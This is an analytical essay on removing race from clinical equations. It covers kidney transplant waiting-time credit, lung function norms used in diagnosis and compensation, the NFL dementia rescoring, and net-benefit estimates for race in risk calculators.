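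The committees reasoned that the coefficient could have delayed the referral itself. Some members wanted to exclude candidates who had qualified through dialysis, since late referral happens to patients of every race and may have had nothing to do with the formula. The committees kept those candidates in but required that the result cross 20. Crossing 20 shows that the coefficient changed a patient's status on a particular day, but not that a programme would otherwise have registered the patient that day. Poff writes that the policy gives candidates "the exact amount of waiting time" they would have had under a race-free formula. For time before registration, that is true only if referral and registration would have followed immediately.

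### Did transplants increase?

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They analysed 181,314 adults on the waiting list, 31.1% of them Black, using data from January 2022 to June 2025. Programmes obtained 21,119 waiting time modifications, with a median gain of 1.7 years. A quarter of the gains were 0.9 years or less, a quarter were 3 years or more, and the longest was 21.2 years, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The policy restored 51,061 years of waiting time in total.

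The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before a policy and another to the months after it, then measures the jump between them at the date of the change. The transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) and did not change significantly among everyone else. HCPLive reports the second estimate as an increase of 0.6, but its confidence interval, −1.8 to 0.7, is centered near −0.6, so the estimate was almost certainly a decrease of 0.6.

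A jump at the date of a policy is better evidence of the policy's effect than a comparison of averages before and after, because gradual trends, such as a growing supply of donor kidneys, do not usually produce one. The results for living donors also support the view that the policy caused the increase. Living donors usually choose who gets their kidney, so waiting time should make little difference to those transplants, and the study found no significant change in them. The increase came in transplants from deceased donors, which the network allocates partly by waiting time.

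The study can't fully separate the policy's effect from that of the ban on race-based formulas, because it has only 12 months of data before the policy and the ban took effect in the middle of them. It also can't rule out anything else that helped Black candidates in particular in early 2023. In addition, candidates received the credit gradually. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 6,103 completed modifications in the first six months, when only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed that they were finished. Treating the change as a single jump in January 2023 therefore simplifies a process that took at least a year.

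The study also doesn't show how many people received a kidney because of the credit. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a transplant, but some would have received one anyway. It is too early to know whether the policy helped people live longer. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation Associated with*, a press release from one of the hospitals involved, notes that longer-term outcomes need more study.

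Lyden, Miller and colleagues reached a similar result by another method in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications for*. They followed 166,099 candidates over the 14 months on either side of the policy and adjusted for factors such as age, insurance, diagnosis and time on dialysis. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were declining in both groups, with no apparent difference between them after the policy. Both teams used national transplant data from overlapping periods, so their agreement is more a check on the method than independent confirmation.

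After the initial jump, the transplant rate among Black candidates fell each month by 0.10 per 1,000 listings. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates So*, Pranav Garimella, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, said this was because the policy had now fully repaid a historical debt. That may be part of the reason, since a backlog of credit can only be cleared once. But HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports the same monthly decline for candidates of other races, who had received no credit, so something that affected everyone on the list is a better explanation.

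### Who did not get credit

*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes an analysis by Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado, which found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a modification in the policy's first year. Programmes didn't necessarily fail the other 68%. Some patients learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test for the coefficient to distort. Others may have had tests that no one could find.

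Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to*, examined what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients whom the study counts as eligible:

- 109 (39.8%) received credit
- 104 (38.1%) lacked the necessary laboratory records
- 26 had already had a transplant
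- 26 were no longer on the list
- 9 had died

Studies at two other centres found that 26% and 54.3% of such patients received credit. The 274 patients described as "eligible" came from a list of the centre's Black candidates drawn up before staff had checked their results, so some of the 104 may never have had a qualifying result. Others probably had one in the files of an emergency department, a family doctor or an independent laboratory, which the transplant centre's own system didn't show.

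Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old test results to draw on. If so, the policy would tend to miss people whom the health system had already served badly. At Northwestern, however, patients who received credit did not differ significantly from the rest in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation, though a study of 274 people could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. The study also could not include people who died or became too ill for a transplant before joining the list, and the policy does not help them.

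The network has limited ways to find patients whom programmes overlooked. It considered requiring each programme to submit a full list of Black candidates with a decision on each, but collecting new data would have required another round of public comment and delayed the policy, so it asked only for a signed statement that the review was complete. The board tightened the rules in June 2025. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, explains that programmes must now have a written procedure for confirming a candidate's race, record where they look for old results, and tell candidates whether they found any. The changes took effect on September 10, 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025). Programmes must still assess every newly registered candidate, so a Black patient who joins the list today can get waiting-time credit for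 an old test.

### Care before the waiting list

Patients usually see a kidney specialist long before they need a transplant, and a lower eGFR could in principle lead to that visit sooner. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) reports on a study of 574,194 adults in Stanford's health system, which switched to the race-free equation on December 1, 2021. Black patients' estimates fell, as expected, but the researchers found no meaningful change in quarterly rates of referrals and visits to kidney specialists after the switch.

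The study covers one health system, and only 5% of its patients were Black, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the result is plausible, because a doctor deciding on a referral can also consider the patient's other illnesses, the trend in earlier tests and whether an appointment is available. No rule makes referral automatic at an eGFR of 44, whereas the OPTN's rule lets a patient start accruing waiting time at an eGFR of 20. Correcting an equation is more likely to change what happens to patients when a fixed rule depends on its output.

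Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that the national share of Black patients who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% in the two years before the ban to 28.6% in the two years after it. The report doesn't give this figure for other races, so some of the increase may reflect a general shift towards earlier listing.

### Did other patients lose kidneys?

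Because donor kidneys are scarce, moving one person up the list moves others down. The American Society of Nephrology correctly assures patients in a leaflet that their waiting time "will not decrease for any reason", but a candidate with four years of waiting time can still fall behind someone whose total has just risen from three years to five.

L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the 2026 study, said the findings suggest that the policy did not harm people of other races. The number of transplants rose in every group in Li's data, which include kidneys from living donors:

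| Group | Transplants, two years before the ban | Transplants, two years after | Change | Chance of a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13,993 | 16,488 | +18% | 23.7% before, 26.9% after |
| White | 20,998 | 21,843 | +4% | 20.6% before, 21.8% after |
| Hispanic | 9,695 | 10,903 | +12% | 23.0% before, 23.9% after |
| Asian | 3,621 | 4,144 | +14% | 18.0% before, 21.3% after |

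These figures show that most groups were better off than before, but not how they would have fared without the policy. Total transplants rose by 11%, from 49,296 to 54,621, but reordering the waiting list does not add kidneys, so some of the additional organs would have gone to other people without the credit. If Black recipients had kept their earlier share of all transplants, they would have received about 980 fewer in the later period. That is only a rough guide to the number of kidneys the credit redirected, because Black patients' share of new listings also rose slightly and the later period includes five months before the backdating rule took effect.

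The 2026 study doesn't rule out a loss for non-Black candidates either. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 Black listings would have required a decrease of about 2.4 per 1,000 among everyone else, since they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one. The confidence interval for non-Black candidates extends only to a decrease of 1.8, most likely because supply was growing at the same time, which would have hidden part of the loss.

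The objection is right that other patients move down the list, but this is not always unfair. When a Black candidate was already registered and the race coefficient alone kept their waiting time from starting, credit restores the place they should have had. The patients who move down lose an advantage that the old formula gave them. This argument assumes that the estimate without the coefficient was the better one near the threshold, and the direct measurements supporting that assumption come from only 20 people.

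The case is weaker for time before registration, because patients of other races who were referred late get no credit for the years they lost. The OPTN could remove that difference by counting every candidate's waiting time from their first kidney function result of 20 or below, as it already does from the start of dialysis. However, that would favour patients who had regular blood tests, who tend to have better access to care.

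## Lung function norms used for diagnosis, jobs and compensation

In a lung test, doctors compare how much air a patient blows out with an equation's estimate of how much the same person would blow out if healthy. Nobody can observe that healthy figure in someone whose lungs are already damaged. Researchers therefore can't directly check the equation's accuracy for the people doctors most need to test, whereas they can check an estimate of kidney function by measuring filtration.

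### Comparing a breath with a norm

In a spirometry test, the patient takes the deepest breath they can and blows it out as hard as possible. The machine records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and how much comes out in total (the forced vital capacity, or FVC). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests obstructed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Low volumes with a normal ratio can have many causes, including stiff lungs and weak muscles.

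Raw volumes are hard to interpret because tall people have bigger lungs and everyone's volume falls with age. Developers therefore fit a reference equation to healthy people who don't smoke. It predicts a normal volume from age, sex, height and, in many versions, race. Doctors express the patient's result as a percentage of the predicted volume or as a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the result and the prediction:

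z = (measured − predicted) / standard deviation

The current equations use a slightly more general formula, because healthy results don't spread evenly on either side of the prediction:

z = [(measured / predicted)<sup>L</sup> − 1] / (L × S)

Here S is the spread of healthy results as a fraction of the predicted value, and L corrects for the skew. When L is 1, this formula is the same as the simpler one.

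The usual threshold is the *lower limit of normal*, the value that 95% of healthy people exceed (a z-score of about −1.645). Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that 5% of apparently healthy people therefore fall below it without having any disease.

A made-up example shows how much the norm matters. Suppose that for men of a certain age and height, race-specific equations predict an FEV1 of 4.0 litres if the man is White and 3.5 litres if he is Black, and an equation that ignores race predicts 3.81 litres for both. Let the standard deviation be 13% of the predicted value. A man who blows out 2.9 litres then gets one of these results:

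| Norm | Predicted FEV1 | Lower limit of normal | Percentage of predicted | z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.0 L | 3.14 L | 73% | −2.12 | Abnormal |
| Race ignored | 3.81 L | 3.00 L | 76% | −1.84 | Abnormal |
| Black | 3.5 L | 2.75 L | 83% | −1.32 | Normal |

In Harvard Public Health's *The Downstream Effects of Fixing a Racist Lung Test* (2024), the lung specialist Aaron Baugh recalls a worker with severe symptoms who came to the University of California, San Francisco, for a disability assessment. With the spirometer set to Black, his lung function came out as normal. When he mentioned that one of his parents was White, staff changed the setting, and the same breaths then showed significant disability.

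Developers can test a reference equation by checking how well it predicts the lung function of a new group of healthy people. A race-specific equation will normally be more accurate than one that ignores race, because in the data behind these equations healthy Black people blow out less air on average than healthy White people of the same age, sex and height. But "healthy" here means only that a person doesn't smoke and has no diagnosed lung disease, so someone who grew up breathing polluted air can still qualify. If more of the Black volunteers than the White ones grew up that way, a race-specific equation will accurately predict their reduced volumes and doctors will treat the damage as normal.

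A lung function equation could aim to predict either the volume that people of a given race without diagnosed lung disease now exhale or the volume they would exhale if nothing had harmed their lungs. Race-specific equations are more accurate for the first, but doctors often want the second, for which no data exist.

### From a correction factor to an average

The 1974 study of asbestos workers that popularised the race correction in spirometry covered 244 men without symptoms. Its authors, Rossiter and Weill, proposed a factor of 1.132. Dividing a White norm by this number lowers it by about 12%. (Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe the factor as multiplying the White norm, but that would raise it.)

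Rossiter and Weill accepted that social or economic factors might have contributed to the gap, but thought the gap appeared so consistently "that these factors may be unimportant" (quoted in Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, 2025). This doesn't follow, because worse living and working conditions for Black people across the country would also produce a consistent gap. Rossiter and Weill also found no racial difference in the breathing capacity that men needed for a given level of exercise, which suggests that judging whether someone can do a job doesn't require a race correction.

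In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required a race-specific correction to lung function norms in its Cotton Dust Standard to protect Black job applicants. Under a White norm, more healthy Black applicants would have fallen below the cut-off, and employers could have turned them away. The same correction can, however, make a doctor miss lung disease.

Race correction took much longer to become standard in clinics. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, in which 53% made no ethnic correction and most of the others used a fixed factor between 1.10 and 1.15. Equations fitted separately by race to a representative American sample appeared in 1999. The American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart began recommending race-specific equations in 2005.

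In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international collaboration, published the GLI-2012 equations, which had separate norms for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average of the four for everyone else. In 2022 the collaboration used the same data to produce GLI-Global, a single equation that doesn't take race as an input. It gives the four groups equal weight, regardless of how many people each contributed to the data.

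Harvard Public Health reports that an American Thoracic Society working group couldn't agree on a recommendation in 2021, partly because some members feared unintended harm to patients. Five further studies then found that race-neutral equations gave more accurate prognoses, and in 2023 the society endorsed GLI-Global, with some dissent. In much of the research behind the change, Black and White people with the same raw volume, or the same score on a single norm, had about the same risk of death. Under race-specific norms, a Black person had a higher risk than a White person with the same score. This gives doctors a good reason to prefer the single norm, although that norm meets only one of several standards of fairness, and those standards can conflict.

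The American Thoracic Society can't make anyone switch to the race-free equations. In Madhusoodanan's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, James Diao, a doctor who studies race in clinical equations, says the decision is entirely up to each institution. Some laboratories need only a free software patch, while others must replace machines that are too old for it. The society's *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of Lung Function* offers clinicians resources to speed up adoption.

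### Similar accuracy, different decisions

In May 2024 Diao, Arjun Manrai and colleagues, who had earlier estimated the effects of removing race from the kidney equation, published a similar analysis for lungs. They compared each person's results under GLI-2012 and GLI-Global, using data on 369,077 people from American health surveys, a British research database and the American lung transplant list.

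They first tested how well each set of scores predicted 11 outcomes, such as breathlessness, a hospital stay, new asthma or death. The C statistics differed by between −0.008 and 0.011, so neither equation was clearly better at ranking people by risk. Yet the researchers projected that the switch would add or remove a finding of impaired breathing for 12.5 million people in the United States. The table gives some other projected changes.

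| Outcome | Change among Black people | Change among White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume with a normal ratio | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Yearly disability pay for veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

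These findings are compatible because a C statistic depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. Changing the norm moves most White people's scores in the same direction by a similar amount, so their order stays almost the same, and 95% of participants in the British data were White. But the shift still moves many people across a fixed threshold.

At the lower limit of normal, Diao's group also found that for most outcomes, GLI-Global flagged more of the Black participants who had the outcome and more of those who didn't. It flagged fewer of both among White and Hispanic participants. Switching to GLI-Global therefore works much like setting a more cautious threshold for Black patients and a less cautious one for White patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on the relative harm of a missed diagnosis and a false alarm, which a C statistic doesn't measure.

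The harm also depends on which decision the result is used for. Suppose the Black veteran in the earlier example has an FEV1 of 2.6 litres and his other readings are normal. His FEV1 is 74% of the Black norm and 68% of the averaged one. The Department of Veterans Affairs gives a 10% disability rating for an FEV1 between 71% and 80% of the predicted value and a 30% rating between 56% and 70%. If his military service caused the problem, the new norm raises his disability pay by about $4,100 a year. But it also disqualifies him from firefighting, because the standard that Diao's group used rules out anyone below 70%. For a White veteran with an FEV1 of 2.75 litres, the effects are reversed. His percentage rises from 69% to 72%, so he loses the $4,100 and becomes eligible to fight fires.

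It is harder to tell whether race-neutral equations help or harm Black patients being considered for lung surgery. Surgeons use spirometry to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can survive losing part of a lung. Scientific American's *Removing Race from Tests for Lung Disease Could Benefit Millions* describes an experiment published in 2023 that gave surgeons hypothetical cases. Surgeons were less likely to recommend the larger operation, which is more likely to cure the cancer, when Black patients' scores came from a race-neutral equation. If the old norm overstated these patients' lung function, some will now avoid an operation that would have harmed them, while others will lose their best chance of a cure. The experiment recorded only what surgeons would recommend, so it can't show which group is larger.

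That study led the Veterans Health Administration, the largest health care provider in the country, to pause its switch to the new equation in January 2024, when about 30% of its laboratories had adopted it. David Au, a lung specialist there, told Harvard Public Health that the agency had already eliminated racial disparities in lung cancer treatment and didn't want to create new ones.

### How many people would notice

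Madhusoodanan reports that the department also questioned the study's projected payments and expected the new equation to have a smaller effect on people's lives. The article doesn't give the department's own figures.

Judging by the study's numbers, the department appears to have been right. If a 17.1% increase for Black veterans comes to $1.10 billion, they must already receive about $6.4 billion a year for lung conditions, and if a 1.15% cut for White veterans comes to $0.52 billion, they must receive about $45 billion. Together, that would be roughly half of the department's spending on disability compensation, although respiratory conditions make up less than 5% of the disabilities it attributes to military service. The projection is so high because the study applied the rating schedule to veterans in general, whereas the department pays only those whose condition it connects to their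 service. If lung conditions also account for about 5% of the money, the increase for Black veterans would be closer to $100 million than $1 billion.

Sensible Medicine's *Sensationalism Does Not Help Us Understand the Consequences of Race-Based Algorithms* makes the same objection about service connection but overcorrects, putting the likely change in annual payments at only "thousands of dollars". Moving one veteran up one step in the schedule costs at least $2,000 a year, so this could be true only if the switch affected a handful of people.

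Sensible Medicine makes a better point about firefighting, that few people whose eligibility would change are likely to want the job. Career firefighters make up about 0.1% of the population. Even if ten times as many people were interested, the switch would affect the eligibility of about 23,000 people who might want the job, compared with the study's total of 2.28 million. Sensible Medicine wrongly describes all 2.28 million as Black, when most are White people who would become eligible. On the same assumption, about 7,500 of the 754,000 Black adults who would lose eligibility might want the job. Diao acknowledged to Harvard Public Health that many people who would fail the standard have no intention of becoming firefighters.

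Clinics that have switched report little disruption. The University of Colorado adopted a similar equation in 2022, and a survey of about 250 patients there found little change in who was eligible for a transplant. Doctors also consider scans, symptoms and other tests when deciding eligibility. Nirav Bhakta, who co-chaired the American Thoracic Society's working group, says disability pay is different because insurers and government administrators determine the level of impairment from a chart based only on lung function tests. The kidney waiting list depends on eGFR in the same way.

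We don't yet know whether patients will be healthier as a result. David Kaminsky, who co-wrote an editorial on Diao's study, expects it will take years to find out (Lapid, 2024, *US race-neutral lung assessments to have profound effects, study finds*).

### What the averaged norm assumes

The developers of GLI-Global removed race without taking a position on how much of the racial gap comes from pollution, dangerous work, poor nutrition and other harmful exposures. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any averaged norm takes such a position anyway. Their argument starts from the gap between the White and Black norms. If harmful exposures explain none of it, the Black norm is the right one for a Black patient. If the extra exposures of Black people explain all of it, a Black patient without them would match the White norm. An averaged norm lies somewhere between the two, and its position implies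 a share:

implied share = (averaged norm − Black norm) / (White norm − Black norm)

In the earlier example, this is (3.81 − 3.5) / (4.0 − 3.5), or 62%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found the same figure in the results of 2,089 Black adults from a national survey. They tried a range of norms between the Black and White ones, and the one 62% of the way up from the Black norm gave z-scores closest to those of GLI-Global. For Asian adults, the figure was 39%.

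They compare these figures with estimates from a 2025 study, also led by Adibi, which attributed 26.3% of the Black–White gap in FEV1 and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap to social and environmental conditions. If 26.3% is right, the norm for the Black man in the example should be about 3.63 litres, and his 2.9 litres would be just inside the normal range.

The 26.3% figure is probably too low. Influences on lung growth begin with the mother's nutrition during pregnancy, as Harvard Public Health notes, and a survey of adults can't easily capture a lifetime of such exposures. The true share could be well above 26%, but nobody has shown that it is 62%. The 62% figure is a side effect of giving four racial groups equal weight, and a different choice of groups would have changed it.

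The averaged norm also lowers the standard for White patients, which this argument about exposures doesn't support. However much of the gap comes from harmful exposures, the White man's norm in the example should stay at 4.0 litres, or rise if he has had harmful exposures of his own. GLI-Global lowers it to 3.81, so a White man who blows out 3.1 litres moves from below the lower limit of normal to above it. Using one norm for everyone therefore has to be justified by the claim that the same volume carries the same risk whatever the patient's race.

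### A wrong equation that predicts death best

If nobody can observe the target, one alternative is to choose the equation whose scores best predict what later happens to patients. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this idea with an obviously wrong equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, so a small woman of 80 has the same norm as a tall man of 25. They compared it with the two real equations in people who had smoked, had a respiratory diagnosis or had symptoms. The table shows some of the AUCs.

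| Outcome | Race-specific (GLI-2012) | Averaged (GLI-Global) | Same norm for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Cough lasting over 3 months | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.560 |

The wrong equation predicts death far better than either of the real ones because lung volume falls with age and old people are more likely to die. The real equations remove the effect of age by comparing each person with healthy people of the same age, whereas the wrong equation's score partly reflects age. The wrong equation predicts wheezing and a lasting cough no better than the real ones do.

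A doctor already knows the patient's age and wants to know whether the lungs are worse than expected at that age. An equation that predicts death by reintroducing the effect of age doesn't help with that, however high its AUC.

The same problem affects comparisons between the two real equations. GLI-Global predicted death slightly better than GLI-2012 in this group, but better prediction of death is weak evidence that a norm is right. Black Americans also die earlier for reasons unrelated to their lungs, and a score that leaves in some of the racial difference can reflect part of that extra risk, just as the wrong equation reflects the effect of age. The evidence for GLI-Global still has some value, since researchers can compare people of the same age and look at outcomes more closely tied to the lungs, such as breathlessness.

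### What a disability payment should measure

Using lung norms to set compensation adds another uncertain step, because impairment on a test isn't the same as being unable to work. Khazanchi and colleagues trace how the two became linked. In the mid-twentieth century, the US Social Security Administration thought exercise tests were the best way to judge whether someone could work, but it had thousands of claimants to assess. It instead used equations that estimated exercise capacity from breathing tests done at rest. Early studies found that these estimates could differ from measured capacity by as much as 150%, and that the exercise capacity of disability claimants overlapped substantially with that of employed people.

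In 1965 the American Medical Association published a guide that graded partial impairment using spirometry results, expressed as percentages of a norm, along with breathlessness, X-rays and oxygen levels. It gave no evidence that the grades matched what people could do. The 1984 edition added a fixed adjustment for Black people, and later editions gave less and less weight to symptoms. Most American states now use some version of the guide for workers' compensation. Only Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin have their own lung rating systems that explicitly override it.

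Employers and insurers could save money by using the lower norm. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of an asbestos lawsuit, arguing that they didn't meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. It relied on guidelines from the AMA and the American Thoracic Society. In March 1999 Judge Joseph Kaplan ruled against the company, overturning his own earlier guidance. Clinical guidelines didn't start to favour a race-neutral equation until more than twenty years later.

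The AMA's editorial panel agreed in July 2024 to adopt GLI-Global in the next update of its guide, but that update had not come out when Khazanchi and colleagues wrote a year later. At that time, OSHA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and a federal programme for coal miners still required race-based equations for some purposes, while Social Security already used one table for all races.

A new equation won't settle the matter, because compensation schemes try to answer two different questions. One is whether a person can do a particular job. The job's physical demands are the same for everyone, and Rossiter and Weill's own exercise results are evidence against a race correction here. A percentage of any norm is a poor guide to this ability, since a small man with healthy lungs may move less air than a large man with damaged ones.

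The other question is how much lung function someone has lost because of their job, and here the case for race-specific norms is strongest. Suppose asbestos exposure reduces the amount two men can exhale by 0.9 litres each, from 3.5 to 2.6 litres for the Black man and from 4.0 to 3.1 litres for the White man. On race-specific norms they are at 74% and 78%, which puts them in the same band of the veterans' schedule. On the averaged norm they are at 68% and 81%, so the Black man gets a 30% rating and the White man gets nothing, although both lost the same amount.

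But this example assumes that both men started at the average for their race. Given the spread in the earlier example, healthy men of the same race, age and height commonly differ by half a litre or more, which is as large as the gap between the two norms. It is better to test people when they start a dangerous job and compare later results with their own baseline. Workers who never had an early test have no baseline, so any norm gives only a guess at how much lung function they have lost.

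Khazanchi and colleagues want compensation schemes to give more weight to symptoms and daily functioning, and to treat lung function as a continuous scale so that a small change can't move someone into a different payment band. They also want doctors and agencies to encourage people whom the old equations disadvantaged to apply for a new rating, much as transplant programmes restored lost waiting time. For workers whose payments would fall, they propose a transition period in which schemes would accept both kinds of equation. They argue that these workers' old ratings were no more correct than the new ones. That is a fair criticism of the old system, but it also means that nobody can show a White worker who loses money that his new rating is correct.

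### Dementia payments to football players

A similar dispute arose over the norms for thinking and memory used to assess retired National Football League (NFL) players. Under a concussion settlement that took effect in 2017, the league pays former players who develop certain brain diseases, including up to $3 million for moderate dementia. To qualify for a dementia payment, a player had to score far enough below a norm on a set of cognitive tests.

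Many of the doctors who examined players used norms that neuropsychologists had published for diagnosing patients. These norms adjusted for race as well as age, sex and education. Healthy Black people scored lower on average on the tests, probably because of differences in schooling and other social conditions, and the adjustment was meant to prevent false diagnoses of brain damage. Under the settlement, however, a Black player whose score was adjusted this way needed a lower raw score than a White player to receive the same payment. The settlement didn't strictly require the adjustment, but the league challenged some awards when a doctor had left it out.

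Errors have different consequences in diagnosis and compensation. A false diagnosis of dementia can be devastating for a healthy patient, which is a reason to set the norm low. In a compensation scheme, a norm that is too low denies money and care to someone who is ill, while one that is too high costs the league money. As with damaged lungs, the relevant comparison can't be observed, because nobody knows how a retired player would have scored without years of blows to the head.

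Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in August 2020. A federal judge dismissed their case in March 2021 but ordered the parties to the settlement to mediate the dispute over the norms. In June the league said it would stop using race adjustments, and in October the parties agreed to remove race from the scoring and rescore earlier tests. The judge approved the change in March 2022.

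The first results came out that August and covered almost 650 Black former players. After rescoring, 61 of them qualified for dementia payments, and nearly 250 more had a milder impairment that qualified them for further testing and treatment. Race adjustment had decided the outcome for almost half the group. Rescoring can't show how many of these men have brain damage from football, because a norm without race will also classify some healthy people with low scores as impaired. But the settlement has no overall cap, so paying one player doesn't leave less for another, whereas a donor kidney can go to only one patient.

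## Risk scores for heart disease, cancer and fractures

Kidney and lung equations estimate how well an organ works. Most calculators that use race, however, predict the chance of an event, such as a heart attack, a cancer or a broken hip. When the output is a probability, we can calculate how much a more accurate score improves decisions, because the treatment threshold implies how to weigh a missed case against a needless treatment.

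### Net benefit

*Net benefit* measures the quality of the decisions a score leads to. It counts the people who get treatment and need it (true positives), then subtracts those who get it without needing it (false positives), giving each of them a smaller weight. For *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The weight *t* / (1 − *t*) is the ratio of harm to benefit that the threshold implies. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9.

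Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a test for men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. High-grade cancer is present in 10% of these men. The test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, it therefore sends 40 with cancer and 90 without it for a biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is

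40/1,000 − (90/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.03.

This is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Giving all 1,000 men a biopsy would find all 100 cancers, but the 900 needless biopsies would reduce the net benefit to zero.

At a threshold of 5%, a needless biopsy counts for 1/19 of a missed cancer. Giving everyone a biopsy then has a net benefit of 0.053, compared with 0.035 for the test. A *decision curve* plots the net benefit of each strategy at a range of thresholds, so people with different priorities can see which suits them. The two strategies here have the same net benefit at a threshold of about 7%. A young father who is very worried about missing a cancer might have a lower threshold and go straight to a biopsy, while an older man who dreads the procedure might have a higher one and prefer the test.

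Net benefit also depends on calibration, which the C statistic does not measure. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a score's estimates were all ten times too low, a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

### How much race improves decisions

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, used this approach to estimate what patients gain when a calculator includes race. They studied three calculators that doctors already used, for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They applied the first two to adults in a national health survey from 2011 to 2018. For lung cancer, they used a screening trial of about 54,000 people, roughly 90% of them White, and reweighted the participants to match the American population by age, sex and race.

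They didn't have the data to fit new calculators without race, so they averaged race out of the existing ones. For each person, they calculated the risk that the calculator would give to someone of each race with the same other characteristics. They then weighted these risks by how common each race is among such people:

P(disease | *X*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(disease | *X*, race *r*) × P(race *r* | *X*),

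where *X* stands for all the other inputs. Suppose a calculator gives a man a 6.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke if he is White and 9% if he is Black, and that 80% of men with his other characteristics are White and 20% Black. The race-unaware estimate is 7% for both. At a threshold of 7.5%, neither gets a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol), although the Black man's risk is above the threshold.

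The averaged predictions were often wrong for minority groups, if the original calculators are correct. They underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer and Hispanic people's risk of lung cancer. Predictions for White people changed little, because an average lies closest to the largest group.

Yet almost everyone would get the same decision either way. The last two columns of the table give net benefit per 10,000 people.

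| Disease | Decision | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Statin | 7.5% over 10 years | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | Preventive drug | 1.67% over 5 years | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | CT scan | 2% over 5 years | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The few people whose decision changes don't gain much either. Coots and colleagues count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, or would develop it, as 1 and give every treatment a cost *c*, whether or not the person needed it. Treating someone with a risk of *r* therefore gains, on average,

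*r*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *r*)*c* = *r* − *c*.

A person exactly at the threshold should gain nothing from treatment, so *c* must equal *t*, and anyone else gains *r* − *t*. (On this scale, net benefit is (1 − *t*) times the earlier formula's figure.) The Black man with a 9% risk loses 1.5 percentage points by going without a statin. Treating 100 men like him would do as much good as treating 1.5 people who needed it, with no downside.

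Dividing each gain in the table by the share of people whose decision changes gives the average gain per person affected, which shows how close these people are to the threshold. For cardiovascular disease, a gain of 2.0 per 10,000 spread over 2% of people averages about 1 percentage point each. The average is about 0.35 points for lung cancer and about 0.16 for breast cancer.

The gains were larger for the groups whose averaged predictions were furthest off: Black people for cardiovascular disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. But no group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from any of the three calculators. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, told Harvard Kennedy School that race adds predictive power, contrary to what some opponents argue, but that its practical value is often small.

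An average gain of 2 per 10,000 is small, but among 50 million people it is equivalent to 10,000 people getting treatment they needed. This is the benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of using race, such as encouraging doctors and patients to see racial differences as innate.

### When the gain could be larger

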